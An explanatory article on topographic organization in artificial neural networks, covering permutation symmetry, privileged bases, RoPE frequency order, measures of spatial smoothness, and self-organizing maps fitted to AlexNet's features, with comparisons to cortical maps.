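# Topographic organization and locality of features inside neural networks

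## Units, features and three kinds of nearness

Topographic organization means that cells that lie close together respond to similar things. Much of the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer sheet of tissue, is organized this way. In the area that first receives signals from the eyes, neighbouring cells often respond most to edges of a similar tilt, and patches further along the visual pathway consist almost entirely of cells that respond to faces. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots, have no such order by default because their parts have no location. Researchers have tried to give their parts locations since at least the early 1990s, mostly to model the brain. Some now also have a practical motive. *Topoformer* (2025), which presents a language model with a spatial layout, describes spatial order as one of the things that make the brain "more naïvely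 interpretable" than a modern deep network. If that is right, a network laid out as a map might be easier for people to understand and check.

### A layer with two units

A network consists of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers a layer computes, together with the weights on its incoming connections. The unit's value for a given input is called its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

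Take a layer with three incoming numbers and two units. Unit 1 has the weights (2, 1, 0) and unit 2 has (1, 2, 0). Four inputs then give these activations:

| Input | Incoming numbers | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. Input C, for example, is at (3, 3). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so their activation spaces have that many dimensions. Each column is one unit's response profile, which is its activations over a set of inputs.

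One way to measure how alike the units are is to correlate their response profiles, which here gives 0.8. Another is to take the distance between their lists of weights, which here is √2, or about 1.4. The two measures can disagree. For example, if the first and third incoming numbers were always equal, a unit with the weights (0, 1, 2) would respond exactly as unit 1 does, even though its weights are quite different. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, trained image classifiers using each measure.

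A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it need not belong to a single unit. In the table, the value of unit 1 minus that of unit 2 is 1 for input A, −1 for B and 0 for the other two. This difference distinguishes A from B, and neither unit carries it alone. It corresponds to a direction in activation space along which unit 1 rises and unit 2 falls. When researchers refer to a language model's feature for French text, for example, they usually mean a direction of this kind, to which many units contribute.

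Representing features as directions also allows a layer to represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, each of the other two has a readout of −0.5, and a cut-off at zero removes this error. When two are present at strength 1, each has a readout of 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and it makes single units respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

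The usual tool for undoing the mixture is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates the activations $a$ on each input as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the strengths $f_i$ are zero for all but a few entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes or caps the number of entries in use. Each entry, with its direction and its strength, is a latent. Latents often respond to a more recognizable concept than units do, though nothing guarantees that a latent matches a feature the network really uses.

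### Three ways of being near

Units 17 and 18 of a layer are near each other in index number. In most layers this means nothing, because renumbering the units and moving their weights with them doesn't change what the network computes. The numbering of an SAE's latents is just as arbitrary.

Units can also be near each other on a grid, a two-dimensional sheet where researchers assign each unit a position. Truong and Hasson put 121 units on an 11 by 11 sheet. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave each layer of a language model a 28 by 28 sheet and scrambled the positions separately for every layer. Without the scrambling, the model could meet the demand for spatial order just by passing the same pattern from layer to layer. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, fold the list of units into a sheet that is as close to square as possible, so units with consecutive numbers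 mostly end up side by side. These methods all use a separate sheet for each layer. The model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead places units from its vision, audio and language parts at fixed coordinates on a single sheet.

Researchers choose where each unit sits on a grid, and that choice alone does not change the network. Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, placed the units of an ordinary sound-recognition network on a grid and measured how much similar units clustered together. The score was −0.002, where zero means a random layout. It rose to 0.62 when they trained the network with a strong reward for similarity between neighbours.

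Nearness in activation space does not require a grid. Two features are near if their directions form a small angle, which researchers usually report as a cosine, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. People also call features near when they tend to be active on the same inputs, but features can be near by one measure and not the other. The directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might well be similar although no single word is both, while a feature for legal prose and one for long sentences might often be active together even though their directions are at right angles. Of these two measures, only the second is useful for units, because each unit is an axis of the space and any two axes are at right angles.

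Much of the confusion about locality in neural networks comes from mixing up these senses. A finding that a language model's features for biology cluster together concerns directions, each spread over many units. Rearranging the units on a grid would not change the angles between those directions, so the finding does not identify a patch of units that one could switch off. Similarly, a patch of face-selective units on a grid is no evidence that the network's direction for faces lies close to its direction for, say, animals. Topographic training pushes two of the senses into agreement, so that units close on the grid come to have similar responses or similar weights.

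### The maps in the cortex

These grids are modelled on what neuroscientists call functional organization. Margalit, Lee and colleagues define it in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* as the reproducible arrangement of neurons within a cortical area according to their responses. The classic case is the primary visual cortex (V1), which preserves the layout of the image on the retina, so that neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring tissue. In many mammals, V1 also has a finer map on top of this one.

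Most V1 cells in these animals respond best to edges of a particular orientation. Cells with the same preference form columns, and *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* reports that columns of equal preference are typically spaced in the millimetre range, in a pattern that never repeats exactly. The columns radiate from points called pinwheel centres. On a small circle around each centre, the preferred orientation turns steadily through every angle. Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022), in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, imaged the wallaby and found columns about 1.4 millimetres apart in the part of V1 that serves central vision, with an average, from two animals, of 2.8 pinwheels in each square of that width. Margalit and colleagues cite about 3.1 pinwheels per square millimetre for macaques, whose columns are about a millimetre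 apart.

Not every mammal has this map. Jung and colleagues list cats, ferrets, sheep, tree shrews and primates among those with pinwheels, but in rodents and rabbits, cells with different preferred orientations are intermingled in a "salt-and-pepper" layout. Squirrels rely heavily on vision and have a V1 much like a ferret's, but without pinwheels. So cells can be selective for orientation, and an animal can see well, without an orderly orientation map. *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* (Koch, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes the map's function as an open debate, though its recordings in cats suggest a possible function. Cells surrounded by others with similar preferences had narrower tuning, which suits them to picking out contours, while cells near pinwheel centres had broader tuning, which suits surface patterns. The leading explanation for why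 such maps exist is that they keep the connections between cells short.

Higher up the visual pathway, the order is coarser and concerns whole categories. In people, the fusiform face area responds to faces and the parahippocampal place area to houses and scenes, as *Distinct response properties between the FFA to faces and the PPA* describes. Brain scans measure blood flow and average over very many cells, so a "face area" could contain only a small share of face cells. To test this, researchers for *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (2006) used scans to locate the largest face region in two macaques, then recorded from single neurons inside it. Of the neurons that responded to images, 97% were strongly face selective.

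The arrangement of the patches is also fairly regular. Margalit and colleagues scored how much the regions for two categories overlap on a scale from 0 (complete avoidance) to 1, where 0.5 means no relation. In human subjects, they found scores of about 0.7 for faces and bodies and just over 0.4 for faces and places. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, place the patches within broader gradients, such as living versus non-living things and large versus small objects.

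### Measures of order

The most direct test of whether a map is ordered is to plot the correlation between two units' response profiles against their distance on the grid, averaged over many pairs at similar distances. The curve is flat for a random layout, while for a topographic layout it starts high and falls.

The smoothness score reduces such a curve to one number, but researchers do not agree on how. Deb and colleagues take the highest correlation on the curve minus the lowest. Margalit and colleagues instead plot how much the units' preferences differ, as a fraction of the difference expected by chance, and compute

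$$S = \frac{x_{\max} - x_0}{x_0}$$

where $x_0$ is the difference for the nearest pairs and $x_{\max}$ the largest on the curve. If neighbours differ by 0.6 of the chance value and the least similar pairs by 1.0, the score is 0.67. That is about what they found for orientation in macaque V1 (0.68), while a network with random weights and random positions got 0.03 to 0.04. Al-Tahan and colleagues also report a "smoothness", and theirs is a different statistic again, Moran's I. Scores from different papers should not go on one scale.

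Moran's I comes from geography and works on a map with one value per position, such as each unit's preference for speech over other sounds:

$$I = \frac{N}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} z_i z_j}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, and $z_i$ is the value at position $i$ minus the mean of the whole map. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if positions $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of these weights. A row of four units with the values 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 1/3, and the alternating row 1, 0, 1, 0 scores −1. Random layouts score near zero. Rathi and colleagues count all eight surrounding grid positions as neighbours. They obtained 0.96 for a map of verb versus noun preference in human cortex.

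Scanning may inflate that figure because it blurs the map. When Rathi and colleagues applied a comparable blur to an ordinary language model with no spatial training, its score rose from 0.11 to 0.60. A high score after blurring is therefore informative only when compared with a control blurred the same way. Setting weak responses to zero before computing the score also inflates it, because this creates large flat regions, so Rathi and colleagues used the full maps.

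To find the units that prefer one kind of input, researchers borrow the functional localizer from brain imaging. They present, for example, faces and other objects, and compute for each unit

$$t = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_o}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2/N_c + \sigma_o^2/N_o}}$$

with $\mu$ the mean response, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $N$ the number of inputs, for the target category $c$ and the others $o$. The unit counts as selective above some threshold. *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* sets it at 3 for human scans, and Margalit and colleagues used 4 when they scored overlap. For language, Rathi and colleagues contrasted 160 sentences with 160 strings of non-words and kept the units whose difference stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

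The t-value grows with the number of inputs as well as with the strength of the preference. A unit with mean responses of 3 and 1 and a variance of 4 in both groups has a t-value of 7.1 with 100 images of each kind and 3.5 with 25, so a threshold means little without the size of the image set. The formula also doesn't include the units' positions, so one can run a localizer on any network and find face-selective units, whether or not they are close together. The correlation curve or Moran's I can then show whether those units form a patch.

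Effective dimensionality measures how many directions in activation space a layer really uses. The starting point is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations of each pair of units vary together over many inputs. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of variance along a set of perpendicular directions, and

$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

When the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the variance is spread evenly over four directions and the formula gives 16/4 = 4. When they are 4, 0, 0 and 0, all the variance lies along one direction and the formula gives 16/16 = 1. The two units in the table above have eigenvalues of 2.25 and 0.25, so their effective dimensionality is about 1.2. It is low because the units mostly rise and fall together. Margalit and colleagues measured an average of 16.7 in the human brain region that contains the face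 and place patches, compared with 76.8 in the matching layer of a network they trained to name objects without any spatial constraint. Training neighbouring units to respond alike tends to lower the effective dimensionality. Rearranging the units of a trained network does not change it, so a low value does not prove that the units form a map.

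## Why ordinary networks have no order among their units, and the exceptions

The numbering of a layer's units is arbitrary, a property called permutation symmetry. To see why, take a network with one hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output:

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

The input $x$ is a list of numbers. Each row of the matrix $W_1$ holds one hidden unit's incoming weights, $b_1$ holds one constant per unit (its bias), and each column of $W_2$ holds one unit's outgoing weights. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. It is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

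A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a list by $P$ only reorders it. Now replace $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$. The hidden layer's contribution to the output becomes

$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) = W_2P^\top\sigma\big(P(W_1x + b_1)\big) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1)$$

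which is what it was before. The second equality is the key step, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out. Because $\sigma$ treats each number separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. The last equality holds because $P^\top$ undoes $P$.

Here is a layer with three units, for the input (2, 1):

| Unit | Incoming weights | Bias | Activation | Outgoing weight | Old position | New position |
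|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the old order the output is 1·4 + 2·2 + 5·1 = 13. In the new order it is 5·1 + 1·4 + 2·2, which is also 13. Moving the incoming weights and biases but not the outgoing weights would change the output to 1·1 + 2·4 + 5·2 = 19, so all three have to move together.

In a deeper network, one can renumber the units in each hidden layer independently. The inputs and outputs must keep their order because each has a fixed meaning, such as the first pixel or the output for "cat". For *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) trained 10,000 small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each network has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ renumbered versions that compute exactly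 the same thing.

### Every numbering is equally likely

Permutation symmetry alone doesn't rule out an ordered layer, since an engineer could sort the units of a trained network by how strongly they respond to faces and the network would work as before. But ordinary training never does any such sorting. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2018) proves this for fully connected networks, and Piven and colleagues give a short general proof.

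The proof starts before training, when each weight in a layer is an independent random draw from the same distribution. A set of starting weights $w$ is then exactly as likely as its renumbered version, $Pw$, where $P$ now reorders all the weights consistently. Training reduces a number called the loss, $f$, by following its gradient, and renumbering the weights renumbers the gradient in the same way:

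$$\nabla f(Pw) = P\,\nabla f(w)$$

Piven and colleagues illustrate this with $f = w_1^2 + w_2^2$. At the weights (1, 2) the gradient is (2, 4), and at the swapped weights (2, 1) it is (4, 2). One update from $Pw$ therefore gives a renumbered version of the result of one update from $w$, and the same holds after every later update. Since the two starting points are equally likely, so are the two trained networks.

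The proof shows that the units in a layer are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If units 17 and 18 tended to be more alike than units 17 and 900, swapping the numbers 18 and 900 would change the distribution of trained networks, which contradicts the proof. The expected similarity is therefore the same for every pair of units in the layer, and the distance between two units' numbers does not help predict how similar their functions are. The layer may still contain many units that respond almost identically, and a few of them will have consecutive numbers by chance. Consistent with this, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, laid out an ordinary vision transformer on a grid and found that the units most active for a class were on average 10.599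 grid steps apart, against 10.618 expected by chance.

The argument requires that neither the loss on each batch of examples nor the rule for when to stop depend on how the units are numbered. Settings such as the learning rate must be the same for all interchangeable weights, and any running averages that the optimizer keeps must start at zero. Under these conditions, the argument covers common optimizers, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Piven and colleagues show that it fails when a fixed mask switches off the same units throughout training, because the mask distinguishes those units from the rest. Researchers can also impose order by hand. Margalit and colleagues arranged unit positions beforehand, which is why their control network shows some order even without spatial training.

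### Do single units mean anything?

Without the function $\sigma$, the choice of units would be arbitrary, and there would be little point in asking how they are ordered. One could replace the permutation $P$ with any rotation $R$ of activation space, because $R^\top R$ also cancels. Each new unit would be a weighted sum of the old ones, and the network would still compute the same outputs.

If a layer uses ReLU, rotating its activations before the ReLU and rotating them back afterward can change the result. For example, ReLU maps the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Reordering the units and then restoring their order still doesn't change the result. Researchers say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the network or its training singles out certain axes in this way.

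Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether activations line up with such axes. He trained small image autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with activation functions that favoured directions other than the unit axes. To measure alignment, he swept a narrow cone through activation space and counted the activations inside it at each angle. After training, but not before, the activations clustered around the directions that the activation function favoured rather than the unit axes. Bird kept other possible causes, such as the optimizer, as neutral as he could, so the result is good evidence about the effect of activation functions in small networks, but weaker evidence about how strong that effect is in large ones.

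A privileged basis does not guarantee one feature per unit. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy models that differed only in their random starting weights. Each model had to represent up to 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 units. Almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other model, even when the researchers considered only features that both models represented. The models had spread the same features over their units in different ways, so renumbering the units could not turn one model into the other.

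In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each piece of text (token) that every layer reads and adds to. No elementwise function acts on this list directly. *ARO* (2026) shows that, with a suitable normalization step, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. In theory, then, no single coordinate of the stream should have a particular meaning.

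*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the residual stream does favor particular coordinates. In a language model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a cut-off, the researchers used kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers in a list are far larger than the rest. A list of 100 numbers in which one is 10 and the others are 0 has a kurtosis of 98, while draws from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. If features pointed in random directions, each would contribute a little to every coordinate, and the stream's kurtosis should be about 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations.

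Replacing the standard normalization step with one that has no preferred axes left the extreme values in place, so the standard step was not the cause. Rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss, which was evidence against rounding errors as the cause. The most informative test was to train models with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values moved to the axes in which the layers computed. When each layer had its own rotation, the extreme values nearly vanished, although the model learned just as well.

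Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. Adam squares the gradients one coordinate at a time, which gives different results after a rotation. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, has since confirmed that Adam is sensitive to the choice of axes. He trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Under Adam, the pairs diverged at the first update, and the matrices that determine attention ended up 56% apart. Under plain gradient descent, the pairs stayed together. This makes it more plausible that Adam caused the extreme values in the earlier model, though it doesn't prove it.

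The preference for axes may also be limited to a small part of the stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different starting weights. A sparse autoencoder fitted to one copy failed completely on another. After a single fitted rotation, it accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance, and the rotations looked random. If most features had lined up with individual coordinates, renumbering the coordinates would have recovered most of that variance. This result and the extreme values could both be explained if a few coordinates stand out while most features are not aligned with the axes.

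A privileged basis makes units meaningful but doesn't put them in order. ReLU applies the same function to every axis, and Singh shows that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect Adam.

### Exceptions in the wiring

Renumbering a network's units leaves its computation unchanged only if it preserves the pattern of connections. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a network's permutation symmetries as the ways of mapping its graph of connections onto itself. An architecture that connects some units differently from others, or gives them fixed roles, therefore allows fewer such renumberings, and a unit's index can then carry information.

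Convolutional networks, which process images, are the most familiar exception. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and its output has a height, a width and a number of channels, one per filter. Two units of the same channel at neighbouring positions have the same weights and take input from overlapping patches of the image, so they often respond alike. Moving one of them would break the link to its patch. The channels have no such constraint, so their order is arbitrary.

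These networks therefore have a map of the image from the start. Mohsenzadeh, Mullin and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Visual Center-Periphery Spatial Organization in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared such a map with brain scans of 15 people who viewed 156 images. For each position in a layer, they measured how differently the network responded to each pair of images, and did the same for several brain regions. Positions near the centre best matched the fusiform gyrus, which contains the face area. In the early layers, positions near the edge matched the region that responds to scenes. Because the network uses the same filters everywhere, this pattern probably reflects where photographers put faces and scenery, and it is not evidence that training sorted the units.

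AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a second kind of order. Its designers split it between two graphics processors with limited memory, and in several layers the channels on one processor received no input from those on the other. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting division in the first layer, where one group of 48 channels consists mostly of black-and-white edge detectors and the other group of 48 mostly of colour detectors. AlexNet's designers reported that this happened in every training run, though which processor got which kind varied.

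In AlexNet's first layer, two channels with nearby numbers are more likely to be of the same kind than two distant ones, because they are more likely to be in the same group. The channels within a group have no order. The split reduces the number of ways to renumber the layer without changing the network's output from about 10¹⁵⁰ to about 3 × 10¹²², including those that swap the two groups. Attention heads divide a transformer in a similar way. The dimensions of one head work together, while the heads of a layer are usually interchangeable.

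### Frequency, rank and depth

Many attention heads have a finer internal order, which comes from how the model encodes word positions. For each token, a head computes a query and a key, each a list of typically 128 numbers. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum determines how much the first token attends to the second. Without the position information, reordering the dimensions of the queries and keys together would change nothing.

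Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most open language models use, removes this freedom. It groups the dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FASA*, give the speed of pair $i$ as

$$\theta_i = B^{-2(i-1)/d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $B$ is a constant. With $d = 128$ and $B = 10{,}000$, the first pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the last about every 54,000. Each pair turns about 13% more slowly than the one before it. Swapping a fast pair with a slow one would change the attention scores, so the order is fixed before training starts.

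Several measurements from 2026 indicate that trained models put this order to use:

- *LeRoPE* (2026) describes an unbroken band of frequencies in which queries and keys are unusually large. It appears early in training, and its location depends on $B$ and on the length of the training texts.
- *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that a model trained on a simplified retrieval task used only a limited range of frequencies, and that the range depended on how far back the model had to look.
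- *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) finds that heads which attend to the preceding token rely mostly on fast pairs.
- Wang and colleagues used 16 of a head's 64 pairs to predict which 256 tokens the full head would score highest, and got 60% of them right, compared with 4% for a random choice.

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026). Bayram hid a random passphrase in a long text and asked the language model OLMo-2 to repeat it. Certain heads copy such facts from earlier in the text. When he set the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions to zero in 30 of these heads, recall fell from 100% to 18%. When he zeroed 32 random dimensions instead, recall was 98%. In a smaller intervention, changing the 16 slowest dimensions lowered recall to 88.5%, while changing the 16 fastest had no effect. The direction of the effect was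 the same in all five models he tested, but its size depended heavily on how he identified the heads.

*LeRoPE* also reports that stopping the slowest pairs from rotating does little harm. This is consistent with the previous finding, because stopping the rotation removes only information about position, while setting the dimensions to zero also removes whatever they carry about the tokens themselves. Together the findings suggest that slow pairs mainly carry content.

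In the models Bayram studied, dimension 1 forms a pair with dimension 65, dimension 2 with dimension 66, and so on. The last dimensions in storage are therefore not the slowest ones, and finding the slowest requires sorting by frequency. RoPE also gives no order to a head's values, the numbers it passes on after it has computed where to attend.

Nested sparse autoencoders, also called Matryoshka SAEs, give their latents a rank. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct activations well using the whole dictionary. A nested one must also do so using only the first part of it, for several sizes of that part:

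$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\| a - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

With eight latents and $M = \{2, 4, 8\}$, the first two latents must give a rough reconstruction on their own, so it helps to use them for broad, common features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the small inner dictionaries learned general concepts and the larger ones more specific concepts. A latent's index indicates only roughly how general it is, since latents 1 and 2 can still trade places, as can latents 5 to 8. The index doesn't indicate subject, so latent 2 might respond to computer code and latent 3 to questions.

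The order of the layers is also meaningful, since each layer works on what the earlier ones produced. In the network that Mohsenzadeh and colleagues studied, the early layers best matched the brain's early visual areas, and the last convolutional layers matched a higher area that distinguishes living from non-living things. In a transformer, each layer only adds to the residual stream, so adjacent layers receive similar inputs. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) removed single layers or swapped adjacent ones in trained language models, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. The work of adjacent layers is evidently related enough that swapping them does limited damage. But depth orders only the layers, not the units within them. Unit 17 of one hidden layer doesn't correspond to unit 17 of the next, although coordinate 17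 of the residual stream is the same coordinate throughout the model.

### Modules are not maps

A network can have groups of closely connected units without having any spatial order. Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each unit as a node in a graph and the size of each weight as the strength of a connection. They then divided the nodes into groups $S_k$ so as to make the following score small:

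$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_k \frac{\text{cut}(S_k)}{\text{vol}(S_k)}$$

Here $\text{cut}(S_k)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave a group, and $\text{vol}(S_k)$ is the sum of the connection strengths at each of its units, so internal connections count twice. If two groups each have internal connections of total strength 9 and share connections of strength 2, the score is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were typically easier to divide into groups than networks with random starting weights, and often easier than networks with the same weights shuffled.

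Renumbering the units does not change this score. If the odd-numbered units of every layer connect only to odd-numbered units, and the even-numbered only to even-numbered, the network splits into two perfect modules, yet units with consecutive numbers are always in different ones. Finding modules in a network is therefore no evidence that it has a map. A network can also have a map without clear modules. If preferences change gradually from one side of the map to the other, neighbours are alike everywhere, but there may be no natural place to draw a boundary.

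### A shuffling test

Anyone with access to a network's activations can check whether the numbering of a layer means anything:

1. Record the activations of the layer's $N$ units on a few thousand varied inputs.
2. Compute the correlation $r_{i,i+1}$ between the response profiles of each unit and the next, and take the average:

$$T = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} r_{i,i+1}$$

3. Renumber the units at random and compute the average again. Do this 1,000 times.
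4. Count the number of times $k$ that a shuffled order scored at least as high as the real one. The p-value is $(k+1)/1001$.

Suppose a layer has four units. Units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, as do units 3 and 4, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0.1. The real order scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63, while the average over all orders is about 0.37. But 8 of the 24 possible orders score 0.63, so the p-value is about 1/3, and four units are too few to distinguish order from chance.

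The shuffle should change only the units' numbering and leave each unit's activations intact. Shuffling the activations would destroy all correlations, so any layer with some similar units would appear ordered. For comparing weights instead of responses, the cosine between two units' incoming weights is a better measure than the distance. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the distance but not the cosine or the network's output.

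A hidden layer of an ordinary fully connected network should score within the shuffled range, though one layer in twenty will fall below a p-value of 0.05 by chance. A convolutional layer should score well above that range if one lists the units of each channel by image position. For query and key dimensions, one can sort the pairs by frequency and test whether neighbouring pairs have weights of similar size. AlexNet's first layer should show an order when compared with shuffles of all 96 channels, but not when compared with shuffles only within each group of 48.

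## Self-organizing maps fitted to a trained network

An ordinary trained layer has no order among its units, but researchers can still map what the layer represents. One method is the self-organizing map (SOM), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, partly as a model of maps in the brain. A SOM is a separate small network made up of a grid of map units, each with its own list of weights. For a layer with 4,096 units, each map unit has 4,096 weights, which define a point in the layer's activation space. Fitting the map spreads these points over the region where the layer's activations lie, while keeping the points of neighbouring map units close together.

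### Kohonen's algorithm

1. Arrange the map units on a grid and give each unit $j$ a starting list of weights $w_j$. The weights can be random, or they can lie on the plane along which the data vary most.
2. Take an input $x$ and find the best match $b$, the map unit whose weights are closest to it.
3. Move every map unit toward the input:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\, e^{-d(j,b)^2/2\sigma^2}\,(x - w_j)$$

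4. Repeat with more inputs while shrinking $\sigma$ and usually $\alpha$.

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $d(j,b)$ is the distance between units $j$ and $b$ on the grid, not in activation space. The width $\sigma$ determines how close a unit must be to the best match to move noticeably.

Take three map units on a line with one weight each, an input of 1.0, a learning rate of 0.5 and a width of 1. The best match is unit 2:

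| Map unit | Old weight | Grid distance to best match | Fraction of the gap closed | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

Units 1 and 3 moved only because they are next to unit 2 on the line. With a neighbourhood width of 0.1 they would have barely moved, and the algorithm would sort inputs into groups without arranging the groups. Training starts with a wide neighbourhood to set the overall layout of the map, then narrows it so that each unit can fit its own inputs.

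Two common measures of a fitted map are its quantization error and its topological error. *GENIUS* (2025), a paper on an AI agent for running simulations, defines the quantization error as the average distance between an input and its best match. The topological error is the share of inputs whose two closest map units are not adjacent on the grid. After the step above, an input of 0.5 would add to the topological error, because the two closest weights, 0.44 and 0.58, belong to units at opposite ends of the line. A map can have a low quantization error and still be badly folded, so one needs both measures.

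### A map of AlexNet's features

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, used a SOM to address a dispute about the brain's patches for faces and scenes. Some neuroscientists regard these patches as separate modules, each with its own specialized origin. Others think the visual cortex has one general set of features, laid out smoothly on a sheet, and that faces and scenes occupy compact parts of it. AlexNet is useful for testing the second idea because its designers set no part of it aside for faces or scenes.

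The researchers ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, through a trained AlexNet and recorded the activations of relu7, the 4,096-unit layer just before the output. They fitted a 20 by 20 map to these activations in 100 passes through the images. The neighbourhood width started at 10 grid steps, half the width of the map.

To see how the finished map responds to a new image, they multiplied each map unit's weights by the image's 4,096 activations and added up the products. They plotted the resulting 400 responses, one per map unit, like a brain scan. For test images, they used the same ones that neuroscientists had shown to people in scanners.

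In tests with 120 pictures of animals and 120 of objects, the map had large zones that responded more strongly to one or the other. It also had large zones for things that are big in the real world, such as tables, and for small things, such as mugs. Smaller clusters of map units responded more strongly to faces or to scenes. Every face image in the first test set activated the most face-selective unit more strongly than any non-face image, and this unit also responded more strongly to faces in a second set.

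The face and scene clusters were also in roughly the right places relative to the animal and object zones. In the human brain, face patches lie within the zone that responds more to animals, and scene patches lie within the zone that responds more to objects. Doshi and Konkle scored how closely their map matched this arrangement, with 0.5 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. The face clusters scored 0.88 and 0.73 on the two image sets, and the scene clusters scored 0.75 and 0.65.

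The researchers also showed AlexNet "texforms", images that keep the texture and coarse form of a picture but are too distorted for people to recognize. The animal–object map for texforms correlated at 0.93 with the map for the original pictures, and the size map correlated at 0.85. Differences in visual texture and shape are therefore enough to produce the zones in both maps, so a zone that prefers animals need not represent the idea of an animal.

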